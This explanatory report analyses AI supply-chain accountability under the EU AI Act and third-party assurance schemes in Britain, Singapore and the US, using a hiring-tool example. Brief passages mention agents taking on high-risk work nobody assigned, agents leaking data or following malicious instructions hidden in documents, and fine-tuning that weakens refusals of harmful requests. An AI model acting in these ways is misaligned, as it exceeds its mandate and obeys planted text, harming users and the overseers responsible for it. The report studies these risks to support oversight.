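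*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives an example much like the supermarket's. A retailer buys a system assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's personnel department then uses the system to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Schnurr, a professor of information systems, thinks these changes would probably be a substantial modification, so the retailer would become the provider.

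Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off through a settings page that the vendor supplies. The vendor might also replace the underlying model with a newer one. How each change is classified depends largely on what the vendor planned for in its original assessment. A vendor that describes many possible changes in advance spares itself and its customers later assessments, but lets more changes through without a fresh check. Schnurr wants the Commission to publish examples of changes that do and do not count, as EU guidance on medical software already does.

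The definition also misses some changes that matter. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to monitor them for deterioration on the ward. The ward system sets tighter alert thresholds for patients whom the surgical system rates as high-risk. The surgical system's vendor releases a planned update that makes its scores more accurate for elderly patients. The update is not a substantial modification, and nobody has changed the ward system. No company has to assess the combination again, even though the ward system now receives scores unlike those in its validation tests and its alerts may get worse.

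A change of purpose can be equally hard to identify. A company that builds a CV-ranking tool on a general-purpose chatbot clearly becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It is less clear whether an employer becomes one when its personnel staff ask a general AI office assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates' skills, then do the ranking themselves. If that counted as a new purpose, thousands of employers could become providers without the means to comply, but if it did not, a chatbot could influence who gets an interview without anyone having assessed it for that use. Agents make a change of purpose even harder to identify, because an agent with access to a company's systems might start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it.

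### What the original provider must hand over

Once a customer becomes the provider, the company that first sold the system is no longer the provider of that particular system. But it must cooperate closely and supply the information, technical access and other help that the new provider needs to comply. Since an amendment in July 2026, Article 25 has listed three things that this includes where relevant:

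- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The company with the new CV-ranking tool could therefore ask the chatbot's seller whether the chatbot is known to penalise gaps in employment, and request access to test this. Including failure modes is valuable because the supplier may have learned of them from other customers, whose records the new provider will never see.

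However, the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use may be enough. A company that ignores it still becomes the provider, with all the duties and no right to the documentation. The exclusion is fair to a supplier that does not want its chatbot used for hiring, but it is also an easy precaution for a supplier that expects such use and does little to prevent it. Since the wording concerns changing a system "into" a high-risk one, the exclusion does not seem to help a vendor whose product was high-risk from the start.

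### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) applies even if nobody has changed roles. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for that system. The agreement must specify, in line with the generally acknowledged state of the art, the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act.

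The paragraph exempts suppliers that release tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence, so volunteers don't have to negotiate with companies they don't know. The exemption probably covers many of the 11,508 software packages that Cesarano and Monperrus counted. It does not cover general-purpose models, so a developer that gives away such a model can still need an agreement.

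The Act does not list what the agreements must contain. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) suggests what suppliers could contribute to each of the provider's duties.

| Provider's duty | What a supplier could share |
|---|---|
| Manage risks | Risks it has identified, what it did about them and how far it tested |
| Govern data | Type and general content of the data, quality checks, known gaps and results of bias tests |
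| Ensure accuracy, robustness and security | Average performance, how much it varies between contexts, likely causes of failure and known vulnerabilities |
| Monitor the system after sale | Significant changes, newly found risks, and patches |
| Report serious incidents | Incidents linked to the component, including those in other companies' products |
| Keep records | What the supplier logs, and the relevant logs themselves |

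The row on records may matter most after something goes wrong. Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents or thresholds behind a particular result. For the hiring tool, the cloud host has the record of the model version, and the integrator could use its agreement with the host to get that record.

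On Schnurr's reading, a supplier would have to answer only requests about something the provider needs to meet a specific duty, and the more a component affects the system's risks, the more the provider may ask about it. The hiring tool's integrator could therefore ask the model developer detailed questions about how it handled gaps in employment, but could ask much less of the company whose software converts CVs into plain text. Schnurr worries that without these limits, suppliers would receive so many speculative requests that they would be slower to answer legitimate ones.

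The Act's information-sharing duties are weaker for serious incidents. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report and investigate them, but does not separately require suppliers to help, so whether suppliers must help depends on their written agreement with the provider. Outside the high-risk category, there may be no such agreement. CERRE (2025) points out that most developers of general-purpose models and the companies that build on those models need not tell each other about serious incidents. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most advanced ones, are the exception because they have their own reporting duties.

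### What model developers owe to integrators

Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models, whether or not anyone uses them for a high-risk purpose. Developers must keep documentation up to date and make it available to companies that build the model into their own systems. The documentation should let those companies understand what the model can do and meet their own obligations. The Act relaxes some of these duties for open-source models that meet certain conditions.

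A voluntary code of practice shows developers how to comply. Its transparency chapter, published by the European Commission (2025), includes a standard form that separates information for integrators from information for authorities. Authorities must request their part, stating the legal basis and purpose, and may ask only for what is strictly necessary. Anyone who receives information from the form must respect its confidentiality.

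The form gives every integrator the same starting point without negotiation, which helps companies too small to bargain. But it has to suit a translation app as well as a hiring tool. Schnurr therefore treats the form as a basis for agreements under Article 25, and expects providers of high-risk systems may need more than it provides.

A company that fine-tunes a model might become a model provider itself. The Act does not settle when this happens, but under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, only significant modifications make a company a provider. According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the main test is whether the modification used at least about a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce the law.

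Very few companies will reach that threshold. For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the amount of text processed. If the developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), a company fine-tuning the whole model would need about 5 trillion to reach the threshold. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs of ordinary customer-support messages sharply reduced models' refusals of harmful requests. At 200 tokens a pair, one pass through them would be a million tokens, or one five-millionth of the threshold.

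The threshold lets companies predict which side of it a project will fall on, and it spares thousands of small companies from writing copyright policies and training-data summaries for models they have barely altered. But it measures the size of a modification rather than its effect on safety. This matters less for the hiring tool, because its integrator must show that the finished system is accurate and robust anyway. A customer-support chatbot is not normally high-risk, so its integrator could weaken the model's safety behaviour without the Act requiring anyone to test the new version. The Commission could narrow this gap by also asking whether a modification creates or increases a risk, although companies would find that test harder to apply.

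### Agreements with every supplier, or only the nearest

Article 25 is hardest to apply when suppliers have their own suppliers. CERRE, the Brussels think tank that published both of Schnurr's papers in June 2026, asked how information could reach the system provider in such cases, and Schnurr describes three scenarios.

- **A system built on another system.** An integrator builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose assistant, which runs on a third company's model. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, uses OpenAI's GPT models. The integrator has a contract with the assistant's seller but perhaps none with the model developer.
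- **A model rented through the cloud.** An integrator fine-tunes a model on a cloud host's computers with data from a specialist firm, and lets the model consult documents that change every day. Its only contract may be with the host, and evidence about the documents may go out of date much faster than evidence about the fine-tuning.
- **Agents that call outside services.** Several agents, each with its own model, work on a task together and use search engines or other web services along the way. The connection to a service exists only while the system is running, so its owner may not know that a high-risk system relies on it. Nor can the provider easily sign an agreement with a company that an agent has yet to choose.

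The system provider could make information-sharing agreements directly with every supplier, however far upstream, or each company could make them only with its own suppliers and pass on what it learns. Schnurr finds that the wording of Article 25 points towards direct agreements, because it mentions only the system provider and the third party. However, one of the Act's explanatory recitals refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system", which may favour agreements along the chain.

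The number of agreements differs greatly. Suppose ten system providers share the same three direct suppliers, and each of those has four suppliers of its own. There are then 12 companies further upstream. With n system providers, s direct suppliers and m upstream suppliers for each direct supplier, the totals are

direct agreements = n × (s + s × m) = 10 × (3 + 12) = 150

chain-based agreements = (n × s) + (s × m) = 30 + 12 = 42

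An eleventh system provider would need 15 new agreements under the direct arrangement and three under the chain. The chain needs fewer agreements only because system providers share suppliers. With only one system provider, both arrangements would need 15 agreements, but in the chain each direct supplier would negotiate four of them.

Schnurr recommends the chain partly because of the number of agreements involved. Another reason is that a system provider often cannot identify the companies beyond its accountability horizon, let alone sign contracts with them, but each supplier knows its own suppliers, already has contracts with them and will hear when they change.

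### What gets lost on the way

Information can become much less useful as it passes through intermediaries. Suppose the labelling firm tells the model developer that its staff disagreed most often about summaries of CVs with gaps in them. The developer has thousands of customers, most of whom have nothing to do with hiring, so it might tell them only that the labels passed its quality checks. That would be true, but the integrator would not get the detail it needed. Questions passed upstream can become less useful in the same way, because the developer may not understand why an integrator wants to know about career breaks.

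Warnings may also fail to arrive. If every company passes on 90% of the warnings it should, a warning has a 90% chance of arriving when sent directly, 81% through one intermediary, and about 66% through three. In the example of the ten system providers, an intermediary that withheld a warning would leave all ten uninformed. It might have a motive to do so, since the warning could reduce its sales.

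Companies could reduce these losses without signing all 150 agreements. A supplier could pass on its own supplier's original test report, digitally signed, instead of a summary. Contracts could also let an upstream company send urgent safety notices straight to everyone affected, and let system providers ask that company technical questions directly. Routine documents would still pass from one company to the next along the chain.

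Article 25 still largely does not specify what a direct supplier's own suppliers owe it. If the assistant's seller asks the model developer for test results on behalf of a hiring-tool company, the developer's duty to answer depends mostly on its contract with the seller. Schnurr asks the Commission for guidance on how far up the supply chain the duties should extend.

### Three channels for different kinds of information

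Schnurr distinguishes three channels for sharing information, because some information is too sensitive to send to every customer and some is so general that sending it to each one separately wastes time.

| Channel | Suitable information | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | A component's purpose, functions and versions | Nothing confidential or specific to one customer |
| Confidential exchange between two companies | Test results, test methods and performance in the customer's setting | The supplier repeats the work for each customer, and small customers have little leverage |
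| Regulator or trusted third party | Security weaknesses, data sources and internal procedures | The system provider may receive a conclusion without the evidence behind it |

The model developer in the hiring example could publish the languages it had tested the model in and show the integrator its results on CVs under a non-disclosure agreement. It could also let a trusted third party inspect the labelling instructions and confirm, without revealing them to competitors, that they did not reward unbroken careers.

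The last channel has an uncertain legal basis because Article 25 only requires suppliers to inform the system provider. Companies can arrange by contract for a third party to check the information and report to the provider. Sending it to a regulator instead would change who is entitled to receive it, so Schnurr thinks the Commission would have to explain when this satisfied the supplier's duty. It would also leave the provider responsible for a risk disclosed only to the regulator.

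Suppliers need to tell customers things they would not know to ask about, such as a model update ("push"), and customers need to be able to get answers to questions about their own products ("pull"). Schnurr recommends that agreements cover both, and that information also flow upstream so that suppliers learn of incidents involving their components.

The distinction between push and pull comes from the Multi-Actor Governance Framework, a proposal for standards on sharing assurance information that the Global Digital Foundation began developing while the AI Act was still a draft. In *Assurance in the AI value chain*, the foundation calls the framework a "minimum viable solution" and wants industry to lead its development, with other groups taking part. Schnurr is mainly concerned with what a system provider needs to comply with the Act, whereas the framework is meant to let every company in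 a chain, and outsiders with a stake in the system, hold the others to account. A rejected applicant might benefit from this broader aim but would not be a party to an agreement between two companies. However, because the framework is voluntary, it gives a reluctant supplier no reason to share information, which Article 25 legally requires.

### Who would gain from a narrow duty

Schnurr would limit the duties in paragraph 4 to suppliers that have a direct contract with the system provider concerning the high-risk system. Under Schnurr's approach, suppliers could also avoid the duties by ruling out high-risk uses in their terms, although paragraph 4 contains no such exception. Those terms would not protect a supplier that had a contract concerning the high-risk system and had either marketed its product for high-risk uses or knowingly accepted them.

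Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series. CERRE discussed the drafts privately with its corporate members, regulators, EU institutions and civil society, and says the views are Schnurr's own. A narrow duty would still suit large suppliers such as Microsoft, because fewer of their customers would be entitled to detailed information.

The limit makes sense for a search engine that an agent happens to consult. Without it, the operators of almost any online service could have duties towards systems they have never heard of, and some might respond by blocking AI agents. The limit makes less sense for a model that performs most of a hiring tool's functions but reaches the integrator through an assistant's seller. The model's developer would then have to give the integrator only the general documentation under Article 53. Schnurr's measure,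 how much a component affects the system's risks, could help decide which suppliers have a duty as well as how much they must disclose.

Other industry groups also want duties to match what each company knows and controls. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, from the software trade association BSA, argues that this avoids impossible obligations and protects customers better. *Distributing Risk in the AI Value Chain* (2025), from the app developers' trade group ACT | The App Association, reports a similar discussion among American specialists. The principle is sensible, but a supplier can reduce what it knows by not asking what its customers do, so a duty that depends on knowledge also needs some duty to ask customers about this.

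*The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier* (Heaton, 2026) advises small British businesses, on which the Act places almost no direct duties. It presents the Act chiefly as a source of leverage, because the Act entitles companies that build on a general-purpose model to documentation from its developer. This advice is useful to a small software company. But a shop that only uses a finished chatbot is a deployer, and Article 53 does not entitle it to the model's documentation, so it would have to ask the chatbot's seller. Even a company with the right to documents may have no one who can interpret them, so standard forms probably matter more to small firms than a right to negotiate.

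Civil society groups are more concerned about whether the information is true. In November 2026, three non-profits that work on AI policy, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders with several researchers and members of the European Parliament. They objected that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Their letter concerned the most advanced models, but the objection also applies to Article 25. An integrator can require a supplier to disclose its bias tests, but usually cannot check whether the supplier ran them properly.

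The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, doubts in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) that one framework can suit every chain. Written agreements can accommodate differences between chains, but they let the side with more bargaining power decide the outcome.

### What applies at the end of 2026

Most of Article 25 has no practical force yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. These rules will apply to the uses in Annex III, including hiring, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The regulation's stated reason is the delay in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

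Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in 2026 could therefore remain exempt well after December 2027. This gives its integrator a reason to avoid design changes, including some that would make the tool safer.

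The amendment may also narrow Article 25 for regulated products. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the Act, so that some of the Act's duties, potentially including Article 25, need not apply in full. Machinery has already moved to a separate regime. The Commission must write many of the Act's high-risk requirements into the machinery rules, but Article 25 is not among the provisions it has to reflect. A manufacturer of AI-controlled machinery may therefore have to rely on ordinary contracts to get information from its suppliers.

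A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the matching requirements. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. Until those are ready, an integrator has little to cite when it tells a supplier what information the "state of the art" requires the supplier to share.

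The Commission's guidance is late as well. In December 2025 it promised a series of guidelines for 2026 (MLex, *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*, 2025). The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists one set on responsibilities along the supply chain and another on substantial modification. In May 2026 the Commission released draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*), and in July it released guidelines on transparency. By early December it did not appear to have published the guidelines on the supply chain or on substantial modification.

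The same seems to be true of the model contract terms. Article 25 allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to draft voluntary terms for system providers and their suppliers and publish them free of charge. The Commission has supported model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (European Commission, 2025) carries a disclaimer that it is not the Commission's official position. It covers the sale of a finished system to a public body, so it does not settle what a model developer or data supplier owes the system's provider.

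Article 53, by contrast, has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Later that month it asked several developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring, according to Heaton. By November it had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk. Integrators have no general right to see developers' answers to the Commission.

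An integrator can therefore demand a model's standard documentation now, but must negotiate for anything more. The hiring tool's integrator could copy the three items in the amended Article 25 into its next contract with the model developer, and add advance notice of updates and a contact for urgent questions. A developer that wants to sell to providers of high-risk systems after December 2027 will have to agree to similar terms anyway.

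## Outside assurers in Britain, Singapore and the United States

A model developer may refuse to show an integrator its training data, the integrator may refuse to show an employer its scoring formula, and the employer has to protect its applicants' records. All three could instead show their evidence in confidence to a third-party assurer, an organisation that neither made nor uses the system. The assurer would then tell each of them what it had found. This is similar to the shared laboratories for hospital AI and to the confidential checks that companies can arrange under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, but it could work for any product in any country.

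An assurer with full access to the supermarket's hiring tool could have compared the labelling firm's work, the integrator's instructions to the model and the list of rejected applicants. It might then have traced the rejections of women with career breaks to their causes, which no company in the chain could do alone. But the assurer would have needed permission from at least three companies, and usually only one of them would have been its client.

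### Britain's plan for an assurance profession

The British government wants outside assurers to be easier to find and to trust. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the British AI assurance market at more than 524 companies, about 12,500 staff and £1.01 billion of economic output in 2024. Third-party assurers were a fairly small part of that market. The department identified four obstacles to their growth: quality, skills, access to information and innovation.

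Customers struggle to tell a good assurer from a bad one. People could already obtain certificates in AI assurance, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service. The department also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. *Mind the Gap*, a paper from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, describes the criteria for accrediting outside auditors as still evolving. It describes some methods as ready for narrow AI systems, but assurance of large language models as at a very early stage.

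Skilled assurers are scarce because the work may require an understanding of machine learning, law and governance. Research by the department and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found that auditors must also be able to judge a system's wider effects on society. Assurance firms mostly train their own staff because the relevant courses are expensive and often of little practical use.

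For supply chains, access to information is the most serious of the four obstacles. Companies may not share information because they are guarding trade secrets, have overlooked a risk, or are putting the product's release first, and some never recorded it. The department listed five kinds of information that an assurer may need. For the hiring tool, they would be scattered as follows.

| Information | Who holds it |
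|---|---|
| What the system is for and where its limits are | Integrator and supermarket |
| Inputs and outputs, including training data | All five organisations, in part |
| The algorithm and the model's parameters | Model developer and integrator |
| Monitoring, updates and repairs | Developer, cloud host, integrator and supermarket |
| Records of how the system is managed | Each organisation, for its own part |

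An assurer working for the integrator can demand access only to what the integrator holds. Its access to anything else depends on the integrator's contracts with other companies, so it may be limited by the same accountability horizon as its client.

The department considered supporting three ways to raise quality: certification or registration of individual assurers, certification of the processes they use, and accreditation of whole firms. It chose to start with individuals and judged the market too immature for the other two. Assurers often combine several processes to suit one client, which makes a process hard to certify, and a certificate might suggest that experts agree on a method when they do not. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, approval takes six months to a year on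 average. Accrediting firms would be difficult because their services vary so much.

Even for individuals, the department thought it might be premature to set up a regulator and a professional standard immediately. It planned a consortium to lay the groundwork, including a list of the skills assurers need. BCS, the British professional body for computing, had called for registration of AI assurance professionals. It welcomed the plan for professional bodies to help write a code for the new profession and recommend routes to registration.

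Registration would help a customer choose a competent assurer, but even a competent assurer can't examine documents that a supplier withholds. The roadmap is less definite about access. The consortium would work out what information assurers need, and the government would then look for ways to put this into practice. One technical option is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment in which an assessor can run tests without the developer handing over its model. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted this.

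The department also promised £11 million for new assurance methods and planned to open the first round of applications in spring 2026. The government that published the roadmap left office that year, so the rest of the programme depends on its successor.

An earlier British proposal addressed access more directly, but only for national security bodies. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (2024) proposed that companies selling AI to these bodies complete a standard "system card" covering legal questions, the supply chain, performance, security and ethics. A security agency may be unable to tell a supplier how it will use a product, and the card lets it collect evidence without revealing this. The supplier writes the answers, so the agency still needs staff who can check them. Security agencies can make a completed card a condition of the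 contract, but a supermarket buying a standard product probably could not.

### Testing whole applications in Singapore

In Singapore, outside testers have worked directly with deployers. The AI Verify Foundation, set up by the Singaporean government, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The pilot paired organisations using generative AI with specialist testing companies. According to the foundation's May 2025 report, 17 deployers and 16 testers took part.

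The testers examined complete applications rather than the models inside them. A general safety test of a model may not cover the harm that worries a particular deployer. For example, a hospital that summarises medical notes needs to know how often the summaries leave out something important, which a general test of harmful requests would not measure. The foundation therefore advised companies to choose tests that suit the application's context.

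Participants generally lacked suitable test data, so they had to use both people and AI to create realistic cases, unusual cases and deliberate attacks. An employer's past records can help, but they contain only situations that have already occurred.

The foundation also advised testers to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final output. In the hiring tool, a tester could read the CV summaries before the tool converted them into scores. If the summaries presented career breaks as a weakness, the tester would know that part of the fault came from the model, not the scoring formula. This kind of testing requires the integrator's cooperation, because the supermarket normally sees only the ranking.

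Because people cannot read thousands of outputs, many testers used another language model to judge them. The foundation considered this necessary at scale but recommended comparing the model's judgements with those of people. Otherwise, a judge that shares the application's faults may approve its mistakes. In the hiring example, a judge built on the same model might also favour candidates without career gaps.

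These lessons came from companies that volunteered to let an outsider test their product. Such companies are probably more cooperative than most, so the pilot could not show what happens when a supplier refuses access. It also had no comparison group, so it could not show whether outside testing found more faults than the deployers would have found themselves. The pilot was meant to develop good practice, and participants did not receive a certificate that later customers could rely on.

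The foundation followed the pilot with the Global AI Assurance Sandbox in July 2025. The sandbox still brings deployers and testers together, but with more focus on agents, including the risks that they will leak data or follow malicious instructions hidden in a document.

### A framework and its two trials

Customers cannot easily compare results from testers who each use their own methods. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common procedure. It distinguishes an audit, which it defines as a check of a system's results after release, from assurance, which also examines how people designed and managed the system and can begin much earlier.

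The procedure has four components. The first is a responsibility matrix, a table of who should do what at each stage, which the assurer uses to identify the people to interview. These include senior managers, designers, developers, deployers, users and people affected by the system. The second is an interview protocol with questions for each group. The assurer also collects data, code, models and documents, and compares all the evidence with the third component, a maturity matrix that describes four levels of practice from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The fourth is a template for reporting the results and recommendations.

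The maturity matrix scores process and outcome separately. For example, one pair of entries concerns whether a system suits the organisation's existing work. A team might score well on process because it consulted everyone affected, but badly on outcome because the old way of working was still better. Kim and colleagues treat each score as incomplete evidence of the system's quality, and do not claim that good process causes good outcomes.

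The whole system then receives one of four grades, adapted from financial auditing:

1. The assurer did not have enough access to evaluate the system.
2. Access was adequate, but the system fell short of basic expectations.
3. The system met basic expectations, but there was no evidence that it met best practice.
4. The system met best practice.

The first grade is useful in a supply chain because it makes missing evidence visible. If the hiring tool's model developer refused to cooperate, an assurer could record inadequate access instead of passing the parts it could see. That would give customers a reason to ask why, and the integrator a reason to choose a more open supplier. But if every leading developer refused, most products might receive the same grade, and customers would learn little from it.

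The researchers tried the procedure on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees.

| | Document-tagging tool | Housing-allocation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Private firm | Public agency |
| Purpose | Label business documents for later processing | Help allocate housing assistance |
| Stage | Already withdrawn from use | Still in testing |
| People interviewed | 4 employees | 7, including 3 users |

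They also interviewed six experts. Three came from financial services, two were lawyers at a large automotive company, and one was a director at a non-profit. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts, industry organisations and referrals. Each expert heard a ten-minute presentation about the framework, then discussed whether it had gaps and how well it was likely to work. The researchers concluded from the trials and interviews that the framework showed early promise, but that assurers would need flexibility and the timing of an assessment mattered.

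The trials show that the procedure can be used in two quite different organisations and can find problems specific to each, but not that it works reliably. The researchers applied it themselves. They also used interviews about the tagging tool to help write the maturity matrix, then applied the matrix to the same tool, so the first trial was partly a stage of development. The experts judged a description of the framework without using it. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and say that a true test of effectiveness would need a randomised study that followed organisations over time. An easier next step would be to have two independent teams grade the same system and compare their results.

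Two omissions matter for supply chains. The framework lists affected communities among the people to interview, but neither trial interviewed anyone in that role, such as a housing applicant. The four people interviewed about the tagging tool all worked for the firm that used it, so that trial did not test whether an assurer could obtain evidence from a separate supplier. The framework defines a third party as someone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. This could include a colleague from another department, who might get access easily but would still work for the company being assessed.

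### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies can already seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. It applies to an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its development or use of AI. The organisation must assess risks and effects on people, check its own performance and correct the failings it finds. A certifier examines whether the organisation has these arrangements and follows them, but does not certify that any particular product is accurate, fair or safe.

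The standard's controls cover relations with suppliers and customers. An organisation should divide responsibilities clearly among itself, its suppliers, its customers and other partners, and have a process for ensuring that what it buys is consistent with its own approach to responsible AI. It can leave out a control if it justifies the decision. These requirements could prompt the hiring tool's integrator to ask its model developer about updates and known faults. But they do not oblige the developer to answer or set a minimum set of test results that every supplier must provide.

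Kim and colleagues class the standard with guidance that organisations mainly use to govern themselves. An outside certifier independently checks that the organisation follows it. In 2025 UKAS was running a pilot to accredit certifiers for this work, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Accreditation adds a check on the certifier. Because the certificate covers how the organisation governs itself, a customer can have good reason to trust it and still know nothing about how often the product makes mistakes.

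Other services test the product itself. The British Standards Institution, for example, offers to examine a system's algorithms, models and datasets and verify that it performs as intended. A buyer could reasonably ask for both kinds of evidence, because a good test result may not last if the supplier manages updates badly.

### The White House accord

The largest American AI companies have promised to hire outside assurers too. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

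Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that, under the accord, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should establish four layers of control.

| Layer | Who does the work | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and prevent unintended access to other systems |
| 2 | An internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
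| 3 | An independent external auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the other layers and make sure the company fixes any problems |

Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The first layer focuses on cyber security, biological and chemical threats. The auditor therefore assesses a developer's safeguards against severe harms, and does not appear to be responsible for checking for bias in hiring or errors in medical advice. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the four layers gives an integrator or deployer a right to see them.

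The accord creates no new legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, and the companies accepted that it might eventually make sense to put the measures into law.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories agreed on dates in early December. By then SpaceX had replaced xAI on the list. Each company is to have an internal monitoring team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have the board committee meet by the same date. There is no deadline for finishing an audit. Because the auditors are due a month before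 the minimum standards, they may at first have few agreed criteria to audit against.

The accord also leaves open who can be an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not specify what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. The gap is real, but there is reason for caution about the remedy, because Desai heads Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications.

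Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another commercial auditor, adds that rules would protect careful auditors from competitors who charge less by doing less work. This argument too is self-interested, but it is sound, because customers who cannot tell a thorough assessment from a quick one will usually choose the quick one for its lower price.

The industry may write these rules itself. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and leader of the government's AI task force, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. Such a body would have the technical knowledge to write detailed rules quickly, but the companies under audit would help decide what counts as passing.

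### Who pays the assurer

In most of these arrangements, the company being assessed chooses and pays the assurer. An assurer that reports serious faults may lose the client, and one that helped design the controls would be judging its own work. Companies can also choose which results to publish, as some New York employers did with their bias audits.

Suppose a system has a serious fault and each of three assurers has a 20% chance of missing it. A company that hires one assurer has a 20% chance of receiving a favourable report. If it privately hires all three, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one favourable report is

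1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

The company could publish that report and keep the other two confidential. The published report might be honest and competent, but readers would trust it too much because they would not know about the others. A public register that lists each assessment when it begins would make it harder to hide the unpublished ones.

Desai recommends that assurers disclose commercial relationships before they start, document how they manage conflicts and submit to independent quality review. These measures would expose the obvious conflicts, but the developer would still be paying the assurer. Customers could pay instead. For example, a group of banks that used the same model could jointly hire one assurer, which would have a strong reason to look for faults but would still need the developer to give it access.

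Some American proposals would stop developers from choosing their own assurer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes several designs, including a single independent testing body, a government body that approves systems before release, and outside assessors who work inside AI companies. A single body would prevent companies from shopping for a lenient assessor, but an error in its methods would affect every product it assessed. Assessors inside a company would see far more than visiting assessors do, but might gradually adopt the company's assumptions.

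### Access beyond the client

An independent assurer can still produce a weak report if its contract limits what it may examine or disclose. The client can exclude a risky feature, provide only selected records, or forbid the assurer to share its findings with anyone else. A developer that disputes a finding might later press the assurer to narrow the scope. Developers have legitimate reasons for some limits, since a full description of a security weakness would help attackers.

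Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* recommends that policymakers support outside assurers' access to systems, components and documentation, and improve information sharing between those involved in assurance. The non-profit, which brings together companies, researchers and civil society, considers assurance most critical at the level of the whole system. This is also where an assurer most needs evidence from several companies.

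Assurers could help by sharing information where companies will not deal with each other directly. The hiring tool's assurer could ask the model developer's assurer whether it had tested how the model treated gaps in employment. The developer's assurer could answer without giving the integrator the developer's test data. The developer would have to permit such answers in its contract with its assurer, and integrators could make that permission a condition of buying the model. Without such a condition, hiring more assurers may leave assurance as fragmented as before, with one confidential report for each company.

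### Certificates that buyers read too broadly

Desai warns that customers may mistake a narrow assessment for an endorsement of the whole system. Suppose the supermarket received four pieces of evidence with the hiring tool.

| Evidence | What it would support | Why it would not reveal the problem with career breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the model developer under the accord | Controls against severe risks work | Ranking job applicants is outside its scope |
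| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the integrator | The integrator manages AI in an organised way | The certifier did not test the tool's rankings |
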